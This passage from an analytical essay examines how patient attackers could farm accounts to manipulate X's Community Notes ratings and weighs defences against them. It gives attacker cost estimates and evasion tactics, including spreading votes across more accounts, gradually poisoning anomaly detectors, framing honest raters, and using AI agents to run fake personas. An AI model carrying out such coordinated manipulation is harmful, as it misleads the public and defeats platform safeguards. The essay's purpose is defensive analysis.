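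That rule is less reassuring for ratings because, unlike a post, a "not helpful" rating has an effect even though no reader sees it. Rating also requires far fewer accounts than posting, but they must be better. Keeping 200,000 accounts on the $3 phone plans that Selvam and colleagues assume would cost $600,000 a month, so a farm built for cheap posting would be a poor source of Community Notes contributors. But ten good accounts set aside from it would be enough for many attacks on single notes.

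X has not said whether any of the 200,000 suspended accounts were Community Notes contributors, and none of these disclosures documents a state-run group of raters inside a bridging system. This lack of documentation is weak evidence that no such group exists, because X also left out nearly everything else about the farm. X could settle whether any of the accounts were contributors by comparing them with its contributor list and publishing the number of matches.

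### What AI agents change

Even for earlier infiltrators, keeping a false person consistent was harder than doing the routine work. Eostrix automated most of the account's article edits in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use, but may have carried over a spelling mistake from an earlier account. Jia Tan's contributions appeared under two email addresses and, once, a longer name, and the personas who supported Jia Tan had no visible activity outside the project. Someone who runs ten identities by hand has to keep track of how each one writes, what it has said and whom it knows.

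AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, can take over much of that work. An agent can keep a file on each persona, check it before writing, vary the style and keep up minor conversations for years. It could also have made a few harmless contributions to other projects under the name Jigar Kumar, so that the name no longer looked invented.

Agents can't shorten the thirty-day wait on Wikipedia or the six-month wait on X, but they let one person run more infiltrations at once. On the two readers' estimates, running twenty accounts like Eostrix by hand would take between 960 and more than 14,000 hours. If agents did the work and a supervisor spent ten minutes a week on each account, running all twenty for two years would take about 350 hours of the supervisor's time. The ten minutes is a guess, but the total would have to be far too low for labour to become the main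 limit again.

A convincing persona matters less on Community Notes than on Wikipedia, because raters don't have to write anything or build relationships with other users. Agents would help more with keeping the rater's X account active, if X expects six months of activity, and with reading notes carefully enough to predict their outcome. X has no public tool for submitting ratings, but agents can submit them through an ordinary web browser.

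However, when attackers use someone else's AI model, its provider can also observe them. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of likely Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to produce social media content against US data centres. TechRadar reports that the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, often asked for English output and connected through VPNs, which conceal a user's location. X would have seen only fluent English posts. An attacker can avoid the provider's scrutiny by downloading a model and running it privately. Personas written by one model may also share habits, as the two Wikipedia accounts shared a misspelling, but an attacker who knows this can vary the models.

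In OpenAI's case, people used a model to produce propaganda, but the case does not show that anyone used agents to keep up false identities for years. The X campaign in August had a similar subject but could have had a different operator.

### What only the failures can teach

The successful infiltrators offered help where it was scarce. Collin had told his mailing list that his resources were too limited, and one of Eostrix's nominators wrote that Wikipedia "needs new blood in its administrative corps". Jia Tan fixed build problems and wrote tests, while Eostrix checked new pages and reported abuse. Few volunteers want these useful but tedious jobs, and people who are short of help have good reason not to question someone who offers it. Community Notes is also short of help, since many notes stop attracting qualified ratings after the first day. An account that steadily rates neglected notes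 would look like the kind of contributor the programme needs.

Estimating how common such attacks are is harder, because researchers can study only the ones that somebody discovered. Those came to light through an engineer's curiosity about slow software, one committee member's persistence and a confession, none of which a platform could count on. A farmed account also leaves only ratings, with nothing like the hostile code in the xz backdoor that experts could examine and agree about.

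The known cases therefore probably over-represent attackers who made mistakes or did something dramatic. They also leave out people who farmed an account for months and then lost interest, because those people would have left only good work behind. The cases are consistent with many undiscovered infiltrators or almost none.

A platform could better estimate the share of infiltrators it misses by farming some accounts of its own, because it would know how many there were to find. Suppose X asked a separate team to prepare 100 accounts over a year, had them rate honestly, and did not tell its investigators which accounts they were. If the investigators found 20, X would know that they miss about four in five infiltrators who behave like that team. The estimate would be less reliable for attackers who behave differently.

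## Detecting coordination that is spread over months

The rating history of a single farmed account can look ordinary. A group of farmed accounts is easier to find than any one of them, because accounts under common control tend to rate the same notes in the same direction more often than accounts run by separate people.

### Expected and observed overlap

Suppose contributors write 4,000 notes about British politics over a few months, and two accounts each rate 200 of them. If the accounts choose independently, each note that the first one rates has a 5% chance of being among the second one's 200. The expected overlap is:

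200 × 200 / 4,000 = 10 notes

The number of notes that two independent raters share typically varies by chance by about three in either direction from the expected value. They would share 30 notes less than once in ten million tries, so chance is a poor explanation if the two accounts share that many.

The direction of the ratings adds evidence, but only after accounting for the raters' political views. Two people with similar views might agree on 80% of the notes they both rate, which gives them about a 1 in 800 chance of agreeing on all 30. A detector that ignored viewpoint might use an agreement rate of only 52%, the rate for two people who each rate 60% of notes "helpful" at random. It would then put the chance of full agreement at about three in a billion and mistake ordinary partisanship for coordination.

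The choice of note pool matters just as much. If the pool is 200,000 notes on every subject, the expected overlap between the same two accounts falls to 0.2 notes, and two honest followers of British politics with ten notes in common appear to be coordinating.

The number of raters also makes detection harder. The 605,000 people who rate notes in a month form about 183 billion pairs. If each innocent pair had a one-in-ten-million chance of a suspicious overlap, about 18,000 of them would have one. A detector for the whole platform therefore needs much stronger evidence from each pair, or has to look for larger groups.

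### What X does with suspicious ratings

X runs several tests of this kind, called correlated rater detection. According to Selvam and colleagues, X can drop anomalous ratings entirely or refit the model without them to find notes whose scores change a lot. Refitting is useful when the evidence against the raters is weak, because X can focus on the notes where the suspicious ratings affected the score.

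In May 2025 X extended the tests to links between the people who write notes and the people who rate them. BetaNews' *X uses 'robustness update' to improve its flawed Community Notes system* quotes X as saying that the algorithm "automatically prevents those ratings from contributing to notes achieving helpful status". The extension targets groups in which one member writes notes and the rest approve them. The five accounts that Indicator found in the UK election both wrote and rated notes, so they could have left such links if they rated one another's work. Accounts that only rate strangers' notes would leave no such links.

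X's statement also leaves unclear what happens to most coordinated votes against a note, because a "not helpful" rating only rarely helps a note achieve helpful status. Social Media Today interpreted the update as treating coordinated ratings as if they came from one user, which goes further than the words it quotes from X. In Laprevotte's test of the core algorithm, ten established accounts could hide 82.9% of displayed notes, and a single account could hide 24.4%. Counting ten colluding accounts as one would therefore weaken a suppression attack considerably, while dropping all their ratings would end it.

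X recalculates note scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, a check called the rater engagement intercept. It targets heavy use instead of similarity. A note that scores too low without those raters needs more ratings before X displays it. The heavy raters' votes still count in the main score, so an honest enthusiast loses only the ability to get a note displayed without wider support. The excluded group contains roughly 1,500 of the about 1.5 million raters in the data. Selvam and colleagues expect reused accounts to join this group eventually, but an account that builds its reputation with two ratings a day is unlikely to reach it soon.

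### Reuse builds a pattern and spreading weakens it

When ten farmed accounts attack their first note together, each pair gains one shared note on top of the ten or so it would share by chance. No test of pairs could detect that increase. After twenty attacks, each pair shares about thirty notes, like the suspicious pair in the example above.

A detector can find the group sooner by comparing the raters of different notes. Suppose two notes each attract 57 honest ratings, the median for published notes, from a pool of 5,000 regular contributors. If those contributors are equally active, the two notes should share fewer than one rater on average. If 250 enthusiasts cast half of the ratings, the expected overlap is still about three. Ten controlled accounts that rate both notes would raise the overlap well above that. Among thousands of notes, some honest pairs would share that many raters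 by chance, but a third note with the same ten raters would be hard to explain by chance.

The attacker can respond by preparing more accounts than each attack needs and choosing ten at random each time. The table shows the effect over twenty attacks, using the $3 monthly phone plan that Selvam and colleagues assume.

| Accounts held | Monthly upkeep | Targets an average pair shares after 20 attacks | Controlled accounts common to any two targets |
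|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | $30 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | $90 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | $300 | 0.2 | 1 |

With thirty accounts, the overlap between two targets is already about as large as the enthusiasts would produce. With a hundred, the average pair of accounts has probably never attacked the same note. But the attacker must spend ten times as much on phones as with ten accounts, and build ten times as many rating histories. At 325 ratings per account and half a minute per rating, building the histories takes about 270 hours instead of 27. AI agents could do most of this work, so the phones and the waiting period may be the more lasting obstacles.

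Waiting longer between attacks also helps the attacker, though less than it might seem. If two accounts share ten notes a year by chance and three more through attacks, the three extra notes are about the size of an ordinary fluctuation after one year. After four years, there are twelve extra notes, but the ordinary fluctuation has only doubled, to about six. Four times as much history makes the evidence twice as strong, so a platform that keeps old ratings gradually gains on an attacker who keeps using the same pairs. A detector that looked only at the last three months would lose that advantage.

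### Teaching a detector that the attack is normal

Honest behaviour also changes over four years. An election or a new feature alters which notes people rate together, so a detector with an old standard of normal behaviour would raise more and more false alarms. Operators commonly respond by retraining detectors on recent data. An attacker who contributes to that data can then move the alarm threshold as well as stay below it.

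This idea became well known through experiments on internet traffic. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested a detector on data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main connection points. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in data, and raised an alarm when new traffic fitted those patterns badly. To flood a victim with traffic along one route unnoticed, the simulated attacker first sent harmless filler traffic, called chaff, along the same route, so that the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal.

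The detector missed 4% of floods on clean data. A single week of chaff that raised traffic on the route by an average of 10% increased the miss rate to 24%. When the attacker instead raised traffic by 5% each week for three weeks, the attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection. Rubinstein and colleagues called this the "Boiling Frog" strategy, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up.

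Slow poisoning works because the detector learns from traffic it has already accepted. *Antidote* (2009), by the same group, assumes that an operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the detector flagged. Each small increase passes the current test and then helps to set the next one. The group also built a defence that replaced variance, which a few extreme values can inflate, with a measure based on medians, which they barely affect, and adjusted the alarm threshold to match. Poisoning then had little effect on what the detector learned. This defence would do less against farmed accounts on X, because most of their ratings are ordinary and would not stand out as extreme values.

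Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far such an attack can go against a simpler detector, which averages past data to find a centre and flags any new point more than a fixed distance from it. The attacker's best move is to place each point just inside the boundary, in the direction of the point they eventually want accepted. The detector accepts the new point, the centre shifts slightly towards it, and the attacker places the next one a little further out.

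The detector's memory determines how much work this takes. If it started with n points and never forgets any, an attacker who supplies all the new data needs at least

n × (e^D − 1)

points to move the centre by D radii. With 1,000 starting points, moving it one radius takes about 1,700 attack points, and moving it three takes about 19,000. If the detector instead keeps a fixed number of points and discards an old one whenever a new one arrives, the attacker needs only n × D, or 1,000 and 3,000. Forgetting makes the detector adaptable and also makes it much cheaper to mislead.

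A limit on the attacker's share of the data gives stronger protection. If the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the incoming points, the honest points keep pulling the centre back, and its expected shift never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

radii, however long the attack lasts. A 5% share can move the centre by about 0.05 radii and a 20% share by 0.25. Patience alone gains the attacker nothing beyond that limit.

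Kloft and Laskov checked the bound on real web requests and a set of known attacks. For one attack, the formula predicted that the attacker would need 15.2% of the traffic. In the simulation, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Across the twenty attack types they examined, the required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%.

The bound holds only if the detector keeps accepting honest data. If the centre moves far enough, the detector starts rejecting honest points, which raises the attacker's share of the remaining data. X's reputation filter had a similar weakness in simulations, where it removed honest raters and left attackers with more weight. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false alarm rate. If it exceeds a set limit, the operator returns the detector to an earlier safe state and pauses its learning.

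Other researchers found the same weakness in other systems, and then clearer limits to it. Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, applied the idea to network coordinate systems, which give computers positions on a map so software can estimate the delays between them. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how few poisoned samples an attacker would need against several common detectors, so an operator can judge the risk before an attack. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested neural network detectors and found that gradual poisoning could hide some attacks, but larger ones always set off an alarm, either on the poisoned data or on a clean sample set aside for checking. X could similarly keep a fixed set of known coordinated groups and check after each update that its detector still finds them.

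These detectors handled machine data, so their percentages don't carry over to Community Notes, but the formula for a limited share suggests where a rating system would be exposed. Ten farmed accounts with 3,250 ratings between them supply about 0.003% of the 126.9 million ratings in Selvam and colleagues' data, far too little to change a platform-wide standard of normal behaviour. In a small language community with 5,000 honest ratings, they would supply 39%, enough in Kloft and Laskov's model to move the centre by up to 0.65 radii. A separate standard for each community is therefore easier to corrupt than a platform-wide one, but fairer to honest members, whose local habits a platform-wide standard treats as suspicious.

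### When honest people look coordinated

Honest contributors have many reasons to rate the same notes. They may belong to a fact-checking club, follow the same journalist or speak a language in which few notes appear. X also creates some overlap by using notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed to ask contributors to rate particular notes. Two strangers who work through that feed every morning could rate far more of the same notes than they would if they chose notes independently.

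Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations when attackers are rare. Suppose 500 of the 605,000 monthly raters are controlled accounts, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging one honest rater in a thousand. It would flag 400 controlled accounts and about 600 honest people, so most of its accusations would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged only one honest rater in ten thousand, about 13% of the accounts it flagged would be honest. These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure because nobody has a reliable list of which contributors are coordinating. Chuai and colleagues faced the same obstacle and could not separate honest backlash from organised voting.

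A wrong accusation can also change which notes appear. If the detector drops the ratings of a well-organised group on one side of politics, notes that needed its support may no longer have enough approval from that side. An attacker could try to cause such mistakes by having accounts they control copy an honest contributor's public ratings until the detector groups the contributor with those accounts. Kloft and Laskov describe a related tactic, the "red herring" attack, in which someone floods a detector with junk so that its operator tires of false alarms and turns it off.

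How much these errors matter depends on what X does with a flagged account. To suspend someone for joining a conspiracy, X needs evidence of who controls the account or what its owner intended, and overlapping ratings provide neither. X needs much less evidence to reduce the combined weight of similar ratings. The Telegram subscribers who voted against the Kennedy note may all have been real and sincere, but a hundred people answering one appeal provide less independent information than a hundred who found the note themselves. X can reasonably discount their votes without accusing any of them of fraud. It should still give those votes some weight, because a group of knowledgeable volunteers may be right and each member did cast a vote.

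### Who gains from open data

X said that the May 2025 extension uses only public data and has public effects, unlike systems that rely on private data or secretly limit accounts. Anyone can therefore check whether the detector treats one political side more harshly. But at least in this part of its defence, X gives up the kind of evidence that linked the Wikipedia accounts in the midterm case, some of which shared devices and locations.

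Openness also lets attackers test whether the detector would group their accounts together, and change how the accounts behave before using them. They need to examine only their own accounts, while an investigator has to search more than a million.

But investigators outside X have done much of the work that exposed manipulation, including the analysis of the UK accounts. Mohammadi and colleagues have released a cleaned dataset and code, and built monthly networks of interactions among contributors over the programme's first four years. These networks are particularly useful for detecting slow attacks, because researchers can see whether a group forms, goes quiet and returns for the next election. Without public data, only X could look for such patterns, and outsiders would have to trust what it reported.

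Kloft and Laskov cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The rule supports publishing the code, but it is less clear whether it supports publishing the ratings, since a cipher with a public design still needs a secret key. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, which is about the platform's separate system for recommending posts, argues that the risk of gaming is not in principle a reason for secrecy, because a platform can detect gaming and make its algorithm more resistant to it. It adds that this is harder for a company that has let many of its engineers go. If a platform published a detector and then neglected it, attackers could keep refining their methods against a system that did not change.

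As a possible compromise, X could withhold ratings until a note's status has locked. Attackers would still see whether the note was on display, but they could no longer use the ratings during the vote to measure precisely how far a push had moved it and how many more votes it needed. X could also lengthen the period in which ratings count towards reputation, which Community Notes limits to 48 hours because the data then become public. A researcher tracing a year-long campaign would lose almost nothing by waiting the extra 12 days. The delay would mainly hurt outsiders trying to expose an attack while X could still reverse it, and their work would matter most in the last days before an election.

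## Defences that limit influence without identifying the attacker

A detector has to work out which accounts one person controls, and a patient attacker can make that very difficult. Other defences limit what any account can do, whoever owns it. Many of these set a requirement that an attacker can meet given enough time. Each defence is therefore best judged by whether it forces the attacker to keep spending resources over time or only once.

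### Costs that recur and costs that don't

Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, put this question into mathematical form. They were studying systems such as Bitcoin, which anyone can join and where influence depends on a scarce resource like computing power or money. They write C(s, T) for the least an attacker must spend to hold the influence of s participants for T periods. If r is the amount of the resource that one participant needs, there are two extreme cases:

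- If the attacker can reuse the resource in every period, the cost is about s × r, however long the attack lasts.
- If each participant must produce the resource afresh in every period and can't pass it on, the cost is at least s × r × T.

If the resource must be renewed every k periods, the cost grows in proportion to s × T / k. Maleki and colleagues also prove that no change to a system's rules can make the cost grow in proportion to both s and T if its resource is reusable, transferable and divisible, and splitting it among accounts loses no influence. Much of the proof follows directly from the definitions, and their graphs plot the formulas rather than data from real attacks, so the result is more useful for sorting defences than as evidence about any of them.

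An account's rating record on X is mostly a reusable resource, because its owner can use it again next year or sell it with the account. The impossibility theorem doesn't strictly apply, since nobody can split one record among several accounts, but reuse alone is enough to spare the owner from repeating the work. A phone plan is a recurring cost of about $3 a month per account. Ten accounts therefore take roughly 27 hours of rating once and $30 every month. A recurring cost can still be too small to matter.

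### Asking randomly chosen raters

Population sampling takes away the attacker's choice of target. On X, contributors can rate any note they come across, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes. It then compares a sampled score, calculated from the requested ratings alone, with the open score, which uses all the ratings.

X compares a note's sampled and open scores only if the note has at least eight requested ratings, including two from each side. It keeps the note hidden if the sampled score is 0.30 or lower and more than 0.15 below the open score. For example, a note with an open score of 0.42 stays hidden if its sampled score is 0.25, but passes if its sampled score is 0.28, because the gap is then only 0.14.

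Selvam and colleagues, who developed this defence with X, illustrate its strength with a 1% sample. An attack that takes ten votes requires ten accounts in an open vote. If only requested ratings count and each account has a 1% chance of being asked to rate the target note, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts to expect ten requests. At $3 a month each, the phone plans for those accounts cost $3,000 a month instead of $30. Reusing the accounts against other notes lowers the cost per note, but it is still a hundred times what it would be in an open vote.

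On a platform as large as X, the real multiplier could be much higher. If 5% of people answer a request, X has to ask about 160 people to get eight answers. With 605,000 people rating in a month, that is about one rater in 3,800, so an attacker would need about 3,800 accounts to expect a single request. The phone plans for those accounts would cost more than $11,000 a month.

The attacker's cost also depends on the size of the pool. In the testimony on openparliament.ca, X's representative said that more than 30,000 contributors were Canadian. If X asked only Canadians about a note on Canadian politics, 160 requests would reach about one in 190 of them. An attacker could then expect one request for every 190 accounts, which would cost about $560 a month. Sampling from a small community gives better-informed answers but much weaker protection.

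### When honest people don't answer

Random requests produce a random sample of answers only if everyone is equally likely to reply. Suppose attackers control 1% of the pool and always answer, while honest raters answer 5% of the time. The attackers' share of the answers is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = about 17%

If honest raters answered 20% of the time, the attackers would supply about 5% of the answers. If attackers controlled 5% of the pool and honest raters still answered only 5% of the time, the attackers would supply about half.

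Attackers with a 17% share aren't guaranteed success on a particular note. They would supply one or two of eight answers on average, and four or more only about 3% of the time. But if they were willing to promote any of a hundred misleading notes, they could expect to supply four or more answers on about three of them.

X might try to correct the imbalance by weighting each answer by the inverse of the account's response rate. An account that always replied would get a weight of 1, and one that replied 5% of the time would get 20. The attackers' share would fall back to 1%. But they could then ignore 95% of requests and answer only those about their targets. Their answers would also get a weight of 20, and their share on those notes would return to 17%. Getting a larger share of honest users to reply would be harder to exploit than this weighting.

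Honest contributors also take part unevenly. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small minority supplies a disproportionate share of ratings, rates selectively and is substantially more polarised than other contributors. That finding covers ratings in general, so it doesn't show who answers requests. If the same minority also answers most requests, a controlled account that always replies would look like any other very active contributor.

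How X chooses the raters matters too. Laprevotte describes X as showing notes to users at random, whereas Selvam and colleagues say that requests arrive through notifications and the "Needs Your Help" feed. An attacker has no control over which notes arrive in random notifications, but has some control with a feed that contributors can open at any time, if the attacker can keep checking it until the target note appears.

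Many notes may also have too few requested ratings for the check to apply. Laprevotte graded notes using requested ratings and needed at least three per note. In two groups of about 11,500 notes that X had not published, only 5.5% and 28.8% had that many. X may request more ratings for notes close to display, where the check matters most, but an attacker would still do best to promote a note with fewer than eight requested ratings.

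Small samples can also hide good notes. Suppose 90% of contributors would approve of a note. By chance, about 4% of such notes would get three or more "not helpful" ratings among their first eight requested ratings. With balanced raters, three such ratings put the sampled score below 0.30, low enough to block a note with an open score of 0.45. Waiting for more ratings would reduce these errors but delay the note.

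Despite these problems, sampling works well against a patient attacker. Waiting another year does not make the attacker more likely to be asked to rate a particular note, and the attacker has to keep paying for a share of the whole pool. Sampling does not protect against suppression, however, because X uses the sampled score only to block notes. X could address this by publishing notes with a high sampled score and a low open score, but that would make the sample a more valuable target.

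### Letting accounts do only as much harm as good

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, start from the possibility that any rater might be dishonest. Their influence limiter is for systems that predict whether a user, or a group of users who all see the same recommendations, will like an item. It keeps an account of how much each rater has helped or harmed those predictions:

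1. Every rater starts with a small amount of credit.
2. When someone rates an item, the system moves its prediction towards the one that the rating implies. The less credit the rater has, the less the prediction moves.
3. When the target user later gives an opinion of the item, the system checks whether that move made the prediction more or less accurate.
4. The rater's credit rises by the amount of error removed, or falls by the amount of error added.

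The system chooses the size of each move so that the worst possible error is never larger than the rater's current credit. To limit the total damage from n fake accounts to c, the designer starts each account with c/n credit. The harm done by the accounts can then exceed the good they did earlier by at most c, whatever the attacker does.

Under this guarantee, a reputation farmer who builds up credit over a year can mislead the system only by as much as they have already improved it. X's helpfulness score allows far more, because it rewards an account for agreeing with an obvious verdict even if the rating made no difference. Under the influence limiter, a rating that leaves the prediction unchanged earns no credit, so a farmer can't build influence by repeating what the system already predicts.

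### What the limiter costs honest raters

This protection also limits the influence of new honest raters, because the system can't distinguish them from new attackers. Suppose the designer allows total damage of 1 from up to 100 fake accounts, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error on one item. Each rater then starts with a credit of 0.01. In the best case, a rating removes as much error as the rater's credit would have allowed it to add, and the credit doubles. Seven such ratings raise it above 1, enough for full influence. In practice it would take longer, since most ratings help less.

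To protect against 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the designer would start everyone at 0.0001, and an honest rater would need 14 doublings instead of seven. Protecting against a hundred times as many fake accounts therefore only doubles the burden on honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove more generally that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most with the logarithm of n/c.

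They also prove that no algorithm with the same guarantee can avoid the loss. Until an account has rated many items, its record may not distinguish an informed person from a lucky guesser, so any system that limits the guesser must sometimes limit the informed person. In the worst case, the amount of information every such system discards also grows with the logarithm of n/c. With no limit on the number of fake accounts, it would have to discard everything that honest raters contributed. The influence limiter therefore needs some other defence to keep the number of accounts down.

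### Where the guarantee runs out

The influence limiter relies on eventually getting the target user's real opinion. In Community Notes, no single user's opinion decides a note's rating, and X's final verdicts are a poor substitute because attackers can help produce them. The answers of randomly chosen raters would be a better substitute, provided enough honest people replied.

The system also has to measure how much each error matters, or attackers can earn credit on trivial notes and use it to mislead readers on important ones, as they can under X's formula. X could give notes about elections more weight, so that misleading readers about an election would use up more credit. But it would have to judge a note's importance before anyone knew how far the post would spread.

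The order of ratings creates another difficulty, because the first person to give an obvious answer improves the prediction most and later raters who agree earn little credit. Fast AI agents could collect much of the easy credit before honest volunteers opened the app. The agents would still have to be right, so the damage limit would hold, but new volunteers would take longer to gain influence.

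The most serious gap is that Resnick and Sami measure only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction for the item rated. They leave open attacks in which one rating misleads later predictions, and warn that an attacker who knows the algorithm can easily work out such effects in advance. Synthetic consensus depends on these indirect effects, because X assigns each account a viewpoint based on its ratings of ordinary notes. The guarantee would not cover an account that gained a false political position by rating many notes accurately.

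The influence limiter does not penalise an attacker for waiting, since credit stays in the account until its owner uses it. But the attacker has to earn more credit for every further unit of harm, so someone planning a long campaign would have to keep doing useful work, while someone planning one attack would need to do enough only once.

DSybil, a system that Haifeng Yu and colleagues presented in 2009, limits the influence of fake voters on personal recommendations. Each user's software gives other accounts more trust when they recommend something the user turns out to like, and less when the recommendation is bad. Accounts gain no trust by recommending an item that already has strong support. The number of bad recommendations a user receives grows only with the logarithm of the number of fake voters. DSybil suits systems that give each person different recommendations, unlike Community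 Notes, which shows everyone the same notes.

SumUp, which Nguyen Tran and colleagues presented the same year, collects votes through links of trust between people and limits how many votes each link can carry. The number of fake votes that get through depends mainly on how many honest people have linked to the attacker's accounts, even if the attacker creates thousands of them. Community Notes has no such network, and building one would expose contributors' personal connections. A patient attacker could also earn real links, as Jia Tan earned Lasse Collin's trust. SumUp can reduce the capacity of links that carried bad votes, but only after someone has recognised the votes as bad.

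### Making a good record expire

X's helpfulness formula gives a match from three years ago as much weight as one from yesterday. A fading score would reduce the weight of old ratings, for example by halving it every six months. The attacker would then have to keep earning new matches to maintain a reputation that currently does not fade.

Fading alone would not lower an account's score under X's formula, which divides matches by valid ratings. An account with 40 matches in 40 valid ratings would still have a perfect score after both numbers had halved. X would also need to require a minimum amount of recent evidence. If the minimum were 40 valid ratings after fading, an account would need about 4.6 new ones a month to stay eligible. Because only some notes reach a final verdict, that would take about 38 ratings a month, or 19 minutes at half a minute each.

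Ten accounts would therefore need about three hours of work a month. The total work keeps rising with time, and halving the life of a rating would double it. But three hours a month is not much for a funded group, and AI agents could do most of it. Honest contributors would notice the rule more, because someone who took a year off to look after a baby would return to find that only a quarter of their old record counted.

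A score that gives less weight to old good behaviour can also give less weight to old bad behaviour. After a failed attack, the owner could leave the accounts idle until their disagreements with the crowd had faded from the score, and then build a new record. A safer design would let agreements fade faster than disagreements, though this would be harder on honest people who had once disagreed with the crowd.

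TrustGuard, a reputation system that Mudhakar Srivatsa, Li Xiong and Ling Liu proposed in 2005, deals more directly with accounts that behave well and then suddenly change. It combines three measurements:

trust = a × recent behaviour + b × average past behaviour + d × latest change

The designer can make d larger for a fall than for an improvement, so that an account loses trust faster than it gains it. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and d is 0.5 for falls. An account has a long average of 0.95, but only 40% of its recent ratings match. Without the d term, its trust would be 0.675, just enough to pass X's filter at 0.66. The d term subtracts 0.275 for the fall of 0.55, which lowers the account's trust to 0.40, below the filter.

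Penalising accounts for recent bad votes would hurt an attacker who used the same accounts heavily for a week. It would barely affect someone who cast one false vote among twenty honest ones, because their recent behaviour would still be 95% good. Many votes against good notes would not enter the calculation, since those notes might never reach a final verdict. An honest contributor could also lose trust suddenly by moving from science notes to divisive election notes. Heavier penalties make attackers spread out their votes, which requires more accounts, but they don't catch a sleeper account that is kept for a single false vote.

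### Hidden test items

Attackers can also undermine comparisons between ratings and final verdicts by changing the verdicts. Companies that pay people to label data often avoid this problem by mixing in a few items whose answers they already know. X could add similar test notes, such as one that accurately quotes a public document and another that changes a number in the quotation. Contributors wouldn't know which notes were tests, and those who failed too many would lose influence.

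Such tests would catch people who rate carelessly or oppose every note from the other side. They would do less against a farmer who rates honestly until the attack. If an account voted dishonestly on one random note in a hundred, twenty tests would have only an 18% chance of catching it. X could improve the odds by writing tests on the subjects that attackers care about, such as accurate notes that embarrass a particular party. If an account dishonestly opposed half of those, four tests would have about a 94% chance of catching it, though an attacker waiting to suppress just one note would still pass.

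X would have to keep writing new tests, because its public data would help attackers recognise old ones, and attackers would have to keep answering the new tests correctly. AI agents lower the attackers' costs, because a model that can check a quotation against its source can pass a test about that quotation for very little money. Honest volunteers would also spend part of their time rating notes that no reader needed.

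This kind of test is possible for factual questions because people with different politics can check the same evidence, such as whether a note gives the right date for a law. Value questions rarely have an answer that everyone should reach. Suppose a platform asks whether an AI assistant should help an adult plan a dangerous solo climb. One person may put freedom first and another safety, and neither has made a mistake. If the platform picks one answer and removes influence from people who give the other, it is deciding the question itself instead of asking the public.

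The platform could instead test whether raters read and understood the question. It could check whether they noticed that the climber in the question was an adult, or ask the same question later in different words. It could also swap the political party in an example to see whether a rater applied the same rule to both. These checks would catch carelessness and some forms of bias, but they wouldn't show that an answer was sincere. A well-run AI agent might also be more consistent than an honest person who was still making up their mind.

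### One person, one account

Identity checks are meant to limit how many accounts an attacker can control. X already uses two, the phone check and the minimum account age. Proof of personhood goes further and is meant to give each person only one credential, for example through an iris scan or an in-person event that everyone must attend at the same time.

An attacker has to wait only once for each account to reach the minimum age of six months. The attacker has to keep paying for a phone number only if X keeps checking that the account's owner still has it. If X asks for just a single verification code, the owner can let the phone plan lapse afterwards. Raising the minimum age to two years would make an attacker plan further ahead, but it would also keep honest newcomers out for two years.

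Strong proof of personhood would do more against a Sybil attack, because an attacker who now needs ten phone plans would have to find ten people. Proof of personhood would also provide the limit on fake accounts that the influence limiter needs. If that limit were 100 fake accounts instead of 10,000, honest newcomers would need about half as many useful ratings to gain full influence.

But the ten people could be real and still vote as instructed. If ten established contributors each accepted $20 to rate one note, the attack would cost $200, close to the $230 for ten farmed accounts and their first votes. The $20 is an illustration, but paying for votes is an old practice. Resnick and Sami mention a side market around the news site Digg, where buyers could pay to have users rate their articles highly.

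Some people will join a manipulation campaign without being paid, and a test of personhood would not exclude them. Any genuine contributors among the Telegram subscribers who targeted the Kennedy note would have passed such a test, as would the real volunteers whom the Wikimedia Foundation accused of helping to capture Chinese Wikipedia. Recruiting and keeping members can cost more than running software, but a popular channel or political movement may already have them.

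People can also lend their credentials. Maleki and colleagues point out that personhood checks control admission but don't by themselves make continued influence hard to sustain. They count real-time human participation among the resources that an attacker must provide again in every period, because each person has limited attention. This limits an attacker only if the task needs a person, since someone could prove their identity once and then let an AI agent use the account and supply the attention.

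X could ask for fresh proof with every rating. If this took ten seconds, a rating that now takes ten seconds would take twenty. Many volunteers would probably rate less, and attackers who paid people would pay them a little more. A central record of identities would also endanger contributors who criticise governments. Checks that reveal only that someone is a unique person would reduce this risk, though contributors would still have to trust whoever issued the credential.

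### More support or better evidence?

Requiring a minimum number of approvals from each side stops a one-sided crowd from getting a note displayed, but an attacker with accounts on both sides can already supply the four approvals that X requires.

Raising the minimum number of approvals required from each side would hurt honest notes more than attackers. Laprevotte examined 22,596 notes that X had published but his alternative method would not have. Half of them had 12 or fewer ratings of any kind from the smaller side, so a minimum of 13 approvals from each side would have blocked at least half. An attacker with real support on one side would need nine more accounts on the other, which would cost $27 a month.

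Laprevotte's alternative, the precedent rule, compares a new note with notes that X has already published. It describes the ratings on each note with eight numbers, four for each side:

- the total weight of support
- the total weight of opposition
- the number of ratings
- the number of ratings from people far from the political centre

Each rating's weight accounts for how generous the rater usually is, and a cap stops any one rating from counting too much. To qualify, a new note needs evidence at least as strong on all eight numbers as that of five published notes, and its support must have a total weight of at least about eight typical ratings. A past note that X labelled "not helpful" blocks the new one if the past note's evidence was at least as strong on every number. Finally, the new note must still pass all these tests when one imaginary opposing rating with the largest possible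 weight is added.

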